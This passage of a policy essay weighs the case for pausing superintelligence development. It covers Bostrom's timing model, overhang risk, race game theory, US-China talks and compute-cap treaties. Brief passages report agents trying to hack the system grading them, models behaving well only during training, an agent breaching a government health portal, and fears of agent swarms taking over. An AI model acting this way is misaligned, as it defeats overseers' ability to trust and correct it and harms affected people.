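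These outputs shouldn't be treated as forecasts, because a single assumption about preferences changes them so much. The result also depends on whether AI prolongs life. Bostrom (2026) noted in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if it does, and he built his own analysis around that possibility.

#### Bostrom's 2026 model

This time Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone now living will die without some great advance in medicine. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Given a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

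(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

In practice people can also launch later, when safety work has reduced the danger. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe at the start, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

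Bostrom sets m₀, the annual risk of death, at 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 years of remaining life. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to only 0.76% of the world's population a year. His rate is higher because he assumes that people face the same risk of dying every year, when most face a low risk for decades and a high one near the end of life. Far fewer people would therefore die during a delay of a few years than his formula implies. The table shows the formula's results at both rates, assuming that safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk from AI each year.

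| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Best delay with Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Best delay with the actual death rate (0.76%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 12.7 years |

The right-hand figures are a little too high, because people alive today would be older, and dying at a higher rate, by the end of a long delay. Using the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's doesn't change his broad finding that the best delay for existing people is a matter of years. But for someone who puts the danger at 5%, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting a while. The risk that people should accept on the day of launch also falls, from about 10% to 3%.

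Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the wait in Bostrom's model, because the very long lives that superintelligence could bring count for less. Assuming that people are cautious about risking their lives also lengthens it, while assuming a much better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it.

He then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects a burst of progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fast work, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, similarly said a pause might make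 sense at the very end of AI's rapid growth, though it would be risky.

Bostrom also considers a system whose danger is uncertain but which researchers can test as they go. People then do better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it fails. This helps only if those in charge are willing to wait when the tests go badly.

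He also makes an assumption about medical progress that deserves more attention than he gives it. By his reckoning, if medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would result in less lost life than a 10-year delay does at present. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

People also differ in what they stand to gain. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom's model favours an earlier launch for them, and giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the optimal delay. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person might still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, believes the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.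 Bostrom's model allows for part of this disagreement, since anyone who thinks the danger is high enough should want to wait, whatever their age.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis that would count future generations, but said it might never get done. In the discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. His two papers are therefore compatible. Someone who gives even modest weight to people not yet born will want to wait longer than *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests.

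### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Every case for delay depends on risk falling while developers wait. Amodei expects an extra year or two to lower it because researchers can learn so much from today's models. He compares alignment research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If two years of work cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, the gain would be more than six times the 0.76 points lost to a two-year delay in the illustration. Even if Amodei were overestimating the benefit fivefold, the delay would still be worthwhile. But he has not shown that the benefit would be anywhere near that large. He also has a commercial interest in the kind of slowdown he proposes, which he says would let the leading companies keep their advantage.

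Some of the work Amodei has in mind is straightforward. Companies would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The time could also go to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. In an earlier essay, he compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan and warned that AI as a whole was advancing very quickly and was ahead of this research. A scan that reliably showed what a model was trying to do would help with the problem that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct. An extra year would help here only if the research is within a few years of succeeding.

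Fist and Khan would also use the time to strengthen society's defences. AI tools could find and patch weaknesses in widely used software, and governments could improve protection against engineered viruses. This work could reduce the danger even if alignment research failed, because defences against a virus help whether a terrorist or an AI agent released it. Amodei adds that the public needs time to debate how it wants AI to be used.

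AI agents may be able to do part of the safety research. In the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models, they far outperformed two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. If later methods did transfer, and cut the risk by 50% a year instead of 20%, the best delay would shrink from 3.2 years to 2.6, and the risk remaining at launch would drop from about 10% to 3.4%. These figures assume a starting risk of 20% and the death rate Bostrom uses. But people have to check the agents' results, and agents that can improve safety methods can usually improve capabilities too.

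It may be difficult to hold back capabilities research while speeding up safety research. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, called the two "almost inseparable". Training from human feedback, for instance, made models safer but also made them much better products. Fist and Khan think rules could still target specific activities, such as the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, with thresholds based on careful analysis, though nobody has yet worked out where those thresholds should be.

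### Would progress catch up afterwards?

Even a productive pause could do harm if it ended in a sudden leap. This is the overhang objection, and it has five steps.

1. A rule holds down the compute that developers may use for training.
2. Chips, data and training methods continue to improve or accumulate.
3. The rule ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
4. Developers quickly put everything that has accumulated into much larger training runs.
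5. The resulting jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

The second step is the easiest to defend. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) noted that a ceiling on compute would slow AI development but not pause it, because better algorithms and data would continue to improve models. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, has estimated that algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute each year, and that training compute itself grows four- to fivefold a year. On these figures, freezing training compute would slow progress to roughly two-fifths of its previous speed, so an advance that would have taken five years would take about twelve.

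Both estimates predate the acceleration that METR found in 2026. If AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, to a ninefold gain each year, the same freeze would leave overall progress at about three-fifths of its new speed. A limit on compute alone therefore becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

If training compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, a two-year pause could end with a jump of about 20-fold. But much of that growth comes from companies buying more chips, which they might not do during a pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, which gives a 16-fold improvement over ten years but only about 1.7-fold over two. So the size of the overhang after a short pause depends mostly on whether companies keep building data centres.

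People disagree about whether a pause would stop the chip industry. One participant in the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk* pointed out that video games had created the market for the chips used for AI, and that demand for running existing models would continue to grow. This is a good reply to those who expect the industry to stop, but it applies less to proposals that also cover hardware, such as the inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday suggested.

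The fourth step is shakier. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman explained that developers learn from each generation of models, so a huge training run goes better for a team that has recently done a large one. Some improvements to algorithms appear, or become worthwhile, only at larger scale. More capable models also bring in money and talent, and help with the research. A paused company would miss these benefits, so he expected it to catch up only partly. The third step is also uncertain, because governments could raise the ceiling gradually.

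History offers little support for the objection. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for technologies that had stopped improving for some outside reason and then leapt ahead. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Aircraft engineers developed jet engines in the meantime, and when a driver first broke the record with one, speeds rose very quickly for two years. Even then they did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Commenters on the report discussed the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but international tension may explain that growth better than technology does.

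Heninger gave several reasons why catch-up growth might be rare. Temporary bans often last, or end with stricter rules in place. Investors and researchers move to other fields, and although the money might return quickly, the people would take longer. A ban also reduces demand for the paused technology's inputs, which then improve more slowly. He uses nuclear power to show how odd it looks to assume catch-up growth. Its supporters think lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, but nobody expects costs to fall at once to where the 1960s trend would have taken them.

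This is useful evidence, but AI may be an exception because it already has enormous investment and far more uses than jet-powered cars. Heninger's first reason also creates a problem for supporters of a short pause. If temporary bans tend to become permanent, the danger of a sudden leap is smaller, but D, the loss from delay in the original comparison, could grow for decades.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would gain less time than it seems from the claim that a pause would make things worse. Catch-up growth by itself supports only the first. If developers pause for two years and then return completely to the old trend, researchers have still had two years to study the existing models, though they then have less time with each new one. To show net harm, an opponent of a pause must also show that the rapid catch-up is dangerous enough to outweigh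 what researchers learned. Stein-Perlman thought it might be, since time is most valuable when the most dangerous systems are close.

### The 2023 debate on a pause

In September 2023, Belrose made the fullest case that a pause would do net harm, during a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Alexander, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but nobody defended the open letter's six-month pause. Some preferred to pause just before dangerous systems arrived, when the research would be most useful. David Manheim wanted a regulator to examine frontier models much as drug regulators examine medicines, and others wanted a total stop.

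Belrose argued that a pause would increase the danger in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. An overhang would make a sudden leap more likely. And research would move to secret laboratories or to countries with looser rules.

As evidence on the first point, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study. She thought much of their theoretical work had failed or misled the field. She was also optimistic about developers' existing methods. Developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, unlike a brain, so training can directly weaken whatever produces bad behaviour. She reasoned that training should remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does nothing to improve a model's score.

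Several commenters replied that good behaviour during training proves little, because a model with other aims might behave well only to get through it. Belrose also underestimated the simpler problem that bad behaviour can itself improve a model's score. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Training tends to strengthen such behaviour when it succeeds and nobody notices.

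Her other objections were political. She expected any realistic pause to be national, badly designed and hard to end. When a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* described a national pause as a stopgap on the way to international rules, she answered that nobody could assume those rules would follow. She also opposed a global pause, because she thought the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett added that a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended, and cited restrictions on genetic engineering and nuclear power as precedents.

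Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they work imperfectly, and that none has led to global tyranny. Alexander also thought fears of a world dictatorship were misplaced, since when international agreements fail, it is usually because they are too weak. These answers are reasonable for treaties in general but less convincing for a ban that had to last until anyone could train a dangerous model on a laptop, which is why most participants expected any pause to be temporary.

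Katja Grace, who led the expert survey mentioned earlier, had answered some of these objections in advance. In December 2022 she argued that people who expected AI to destroy the world had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. In her view, they were planning to build a safe system before someone else built a dangerous one, when they could also have been trying to prevent the dangerous one. She noted that societies already forgo or restrict many technologies that could be valuable, and that slowing AI could take many forms short of a global ban. Her argument widens the range of policies to consider, but it doesn't refute Belrose's claim that the pause governments would actually adopt could be a bad one.

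*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests testing objections to restraint by asking whether the critic would still hold them after becoming convinced that the danger was real. Belrose's argument passes, since she opposed a pause on safety grounds. Leicht makes a more recent argument of the same kind in *Press Play To Continue*. He grants pause advocates' view of the risks for the sake of argument, but thinks they are mistaken about the politics of moratoria. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres. Such a ban would reduce a hardware overhang, even if it also held back useful work.

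Belrose's point about research is much weaker now than it was in 2023. A pause today would leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4, with faults that nobody could have studied then. Her political objections have held up better, because nobody has shown that a government could begin a pause at the right time and lift it gradually.

Belrose thought nearly all of the catastrophic risk came from rapid, discontinuous progress, and she expected steady progress as long as nobody interfered. That expectation is less secure after METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's contribution. Someone who shares her fear of sudden leaps now has a reason to slow automated AI research, but still has a reason to oppose a freeze that ends all at once.

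## Would rival companies and countries stop too?

A developer can agree that more time would make AI safer and still refuse to stop, because a rival might carry on. Trump gave this reason in September 2026 when he rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when the risk of a rival carrying on is a good reason not to stop.

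### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to stop or continue. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one continues and builds superintelligence safely, it gets 10, and the other gets −10 because it must live with a dominant rival. A catastrophe costs both of them 100, whoever causes it. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if anyone continues. If both continue, each is equally likely to win, so the 10 and the −10 cancel out on average, and each has an expected payoff of −100p.

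| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −10 − 90p; B: 10 − 110p |
| A continues | A: 10 − 110p; B: −10 − 90p | A: −100p; B: −100p |

Suppose p is 5%. If B stops, A gets 0 by stopping and 4.5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −14.5 by stopping and −5 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get −5, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

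Breaking an agreement to stop pays only while

10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p

which means p below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, a developer that trusted its rival to stop would rather stop too. The 9% comes entirely from the assumed payoffs. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 1%, and if winning were worth 50 instead of 10, it would be one in three.

But a race that is already under way doesn't end when the risk reaches 9%. At a 20% risk, A gets −12 by continuing after B has stopped, which is worse than the 0 it gets by stopping. But if B continues, A gets −28 by stopping and −20 by continuing. B can cause the catastrophe by itself, so stopping wouldn't reduce A's risk and would let B win if no catastrophe occurs. At this risk, both sides stopping and both sides racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. With these payoffs,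 racing would remain stable even at a 90% risk.

That changes if a race is more dangerous with two developers, because each cuts corners to keep up. If the risk is 20% with one developer and more than 28% with two, A should stop even though B will not. So a government that justifies continuing by saying "they will do it anyway" also needs to believe that its own effort adds little to the danger.

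Where both outcomes are stable, the result depends on trust. A should stop if it thinks the probability that B will stop is greater than

(1 − p) / (10p)

At a 10% risk, A needs to be 90% sure that B will stop. At 20% it needs to be 40% sure, and at 50% only 10%. The more both sides fear the technology, the less they need to trust each other. But A must also consider what B believes. If A puts the risk at 20% and thinks B puts it at 5%, A should expect B to continue, and will then continue as well. John Strand, who owns a security company, similarly told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

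A good chance of detecting cheating can sustain an agreement when fear alone can't. Suppose B would detect A breaking the agreement with probability d, early enough to resume work and catch up. At a 5% risk, A gains from cheating only if d is below about 47%, so roughly even odds of detection would be enough to deter A. At a 1% risk, d would have to be about 90% to deter A.

The same table applies to two companies in one country, except that their government can change the payoffs by fining or closing whichever one continues. Nobody has that power over the United States and China, so any agreement between them must be one that each prefers to keep.

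### A moratorium out of self-interest

Critics of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence said that no state would find a ban in its interest. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replied in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a fuller version of the game above, and concluded that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if its leaders think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough.

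In their model, one state may be ahead of the other. If both race or both pause, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ the amount of uncertainty. With no lead, P is one half. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost to its chances, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so W measures how much depends on coming first: at W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.

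Write r for the 15% risk from racing, and R for the rival's chance of winning when both sides behave alike. A state should then pause alongside a rival that is pausing if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × R − 1

and should pause even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × R − 1

The second threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose. Below both thresholds the states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, racing and pausing are both stable, as in the simpler game at a 20% risk. They call this Trust. Above both thresholds, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Subversion can also occur when one state is far ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise.

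For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these values of C:

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some of the benefit (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
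| As in the first row, but racing carries a 5% risk | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |

On this scale, payoffs of 10, −10 and −100 give a C of 4.5. In the first row, that value falls in the range where the outcome depends on trust. The second and third rows show that states have less reason to race when cutting corners gives them less of an edge and when the country that comes second still shares in the medicines and wealth.

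The model makes pausing look far too attractive, though. In it, two states that pause lose nothing by waiting, and one of them still builds superintelligence with no risk. The model leaves out the people who would die during a delay and the possibility that nobody learns how to make the system safe in the extra time.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Replacing it with 5% nearly doubles the C at which a joint pause becomes stable, as the last row shows. In the formulas, σ measures how much luck determines the winner, since one side always wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They acknowledge other simplifications. Each state chooses only once and acts as a single person would, without elections or lobbyists.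 Both states know C. The race ends when one side wins, though a real loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. The model has only two players, and adding more would probably make a pause harder to sustain.

Since states act on what they believe about C, the paper also argues that their estimates of C are rising. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter, American polls, new government safety institutes, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that year's declaration by 28 countries. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Only the declaration, which China signed, is evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and signing it required very little of them.

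The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Still, the algebra is easy to check, and it refutes the claim that racing is always the selfish choice. Whether racing is the selfish choice today depends on how far apart the countries are and what their leaders fear.

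### How far behind is China?

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the frontier. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two estimates gives some idea of how rough they are.

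Both estimates are older than METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. They also compare released models, while the clearest acceleration is in unreleased ones. If Chinese companies have not sped up as much, the gap is now larger than estimated. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These views are compatible, because the behaviour of China's leaders depends more on what they believe about their chances than on their actual chances.

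The gap in chips is wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He belongs to a government that wants its export controls to look effective, so his estimate is hardly neutral. The best American chip that Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build up its own industry.

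Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a licensing rule. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes the rule as requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that data-centre operators in those countries need the licence. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

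### The American and Chinese positions

Trump has consistently opposed new rules for AI, though he has been less consistent about chips. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for pacing, he posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Business Standard reported. Bessent has defended this position on strategic grounds, arguing that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said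 people were already using in cyberattacks, is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The Chinese government also rejected a slowdown. On the day of Trump's post, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper "sound global AI governance", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). TechRadar reported that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", while Alberto attributed the phrase to Xi himself. The state-run Global Times accused the Americans of trying to preserve "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

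Yet Xi has repeatedly asked for safeguards. He did so at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

One reading is that China is racing and that its talk of governance commits it to nothing. Alibaba's plan for superintelligence and the effort to replace American chips fit that reading, and no Chinese official has offered to slow anything down. Another reading is that China objects to this particular slowdown but not to restraint in general. Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and his plan has companies in democracies coordinate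 with one another before anyone brings in China. An official in Beijing could reasonably see that as a proposal to preserve the current ranking.

Suppose, in the payoff table, that stopping together is worth −3 to China, because it would be stuck in second place, and 3 to the United States. China would then do better by breaking the agreement if the risk is below about 12%, and the United States only if it is below about 6%. Better terms could close that gap on the second reading, but they would make little difference on the first, because China would be aiming for the payoff of 10.

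Public statements can't show which reading is right, because under either one China would be expected to reject a plan written by an American company. A better test would be an offer that required the United States to give up at least as much as China would, and neither government has made one.

### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks an AI dialogue, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The next exchange was due in November.

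For the channel to work, both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff. An obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already reported a similar breach, by an OpenAI agent, of a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

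In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

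The main AI result that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits how armed forces use AI, and both countries could keep to it while developing new models as fast as they can. Bessent himself told an interviewer that competition would not affect the agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

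McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, though he saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Such talks might matter because, in the game, shared beliefs about the danger make stopping together stable. If both sides learn about the same frightening incidents, each has reason to raise its own estimate of the danger and to expect that the other has too. But sharing too much could backfire. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues build on, developers who know how far their rivals have got are more tempted to skimp on safety. Test methods and accident reports are therefore safer to share than progress reports.

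### Britain's attempt at the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. In September Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, offered Britain as an impartial mediator for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

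Burnham based his case on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham's principles for the compact include human control, transparency, independent verification and spreading the benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of these is a halt or a limit on the speed of development. But independent verification would help anyone who later wanted one, because it would raise the odds of catching cheats.

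Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, so on his timetable the summit would come too late. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain has decided to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A domestic law would cover only one country, but it would give Burnham an example to show the others.

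The harder problem is that he needs the two governments that have just rejected a slowdown. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight schedule among the obstacles. A "coalition of the willing", the phrase in its headline, could sign an agreement without the United States and China. Its members could share safety research and perhaps agree on common tests, but the agreement would leave out nearly all the developers whose restraint matters.

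### Does an American lead help?

Some people think the American lead gives the country room to slow down, since it can use part of the lead to work on safety and still come first. Others think the lead makes agreement impossible, because any joint slowdown would preserve it and China will not agree to stay second. Bessent and Trump think the lead keeps the country safe and that the US shouldn't give up any of it.

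Whoever is ahead can delay their work by no more than the length of their lead before a rival catches up. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and China keeps up its present speed. If the United States stops completely, China catches up after seven months. If the United States goes at half speed, China catches up after 14 months, and by then American work has again been delayed by seven months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but on these figures the lead alone would not give him that much.

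The lead may last longer than this suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did, and a chip shortage may keep them from sustaining their present pace. American companies may also have better unreleased models than outsiders know. Even so, anyone who wants a two-year slowdown without China's participation has to explain where most of those two years would come from.

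In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a large lead makes it easier for the leader to stop and harder to persuade the laggard. If the leader in the first row of the table above had a 90% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it should pause by itself once C is above about 1, compared with 8.9 when the two are level. But the laggard would join only once C is above 3.7, compared with 1.6 when they are level. Between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. Above 3.7 both pause, and neither has to trust the other. An American lead therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but China would have to be more frightened of the technology than if the two countries were level.

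The laggard would need less persuading if it lost less by coming second. Halving the winner's advantage in the same example lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.7 to 1.3. An American government that wanted China to stop could therefore promise it a share of what AI produces, such as new medicines. Selling it better chips would be riskier, because China could use them to race if the agreement broke down.

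## How could a halt be enforced and checked?

In the game between two rivals, a roughly 50% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating when the risk of catastrophe was 5%. Inspectors are more likely to find a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of chips for months and as much electricity as a small city, than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick. Plans for enforcing a halt therefore concentrate on the chips. A draft treaty of November 2025 would cap the compute anyone may use for training. In July 2026, Finke asked how a cap on compute should end and who should decide. The "hardwired" pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in October 2026 would change what new chips can do.

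### A treaty that caps training compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares demand might work. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads. In their plan, the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so that the agreement could be changed quickly. The coalition would include as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt might last for decades.

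The treaty sorts training runs by their total compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

These limits are low by today's standards.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Could someone train it under the treaty? |
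|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | Yes, with approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 10²⁷ | About 1,000 | No |

The two middle estimates come from Scher and colleagues. The others are rough calculations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and learned from about 300 billion tokens (D), so the 6 × N × D rule gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. For Astra, 100,000 chips each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform about 10²⁷ operations in five months.

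Anyone can already download the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI that is safe, but it would ban training another model the size of these two. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. A low limit also gives inspectors more time. If the cap were as high as Astra's training run, a legal data centre would already have everything it needed to go further. With a cap of 10²⁴, a violator using today's methods would need a training run about 1,000 times larger than any legal one just to match Astra.

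Better methods would shrink that margin. If efficiency tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as Astra after a little more than six years. If efficiency grew ninefold each year, it would take about three years. A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke noted. The coalition could lower the cap, but each reduction would bring smaller computers under the rules and more people under inspection.

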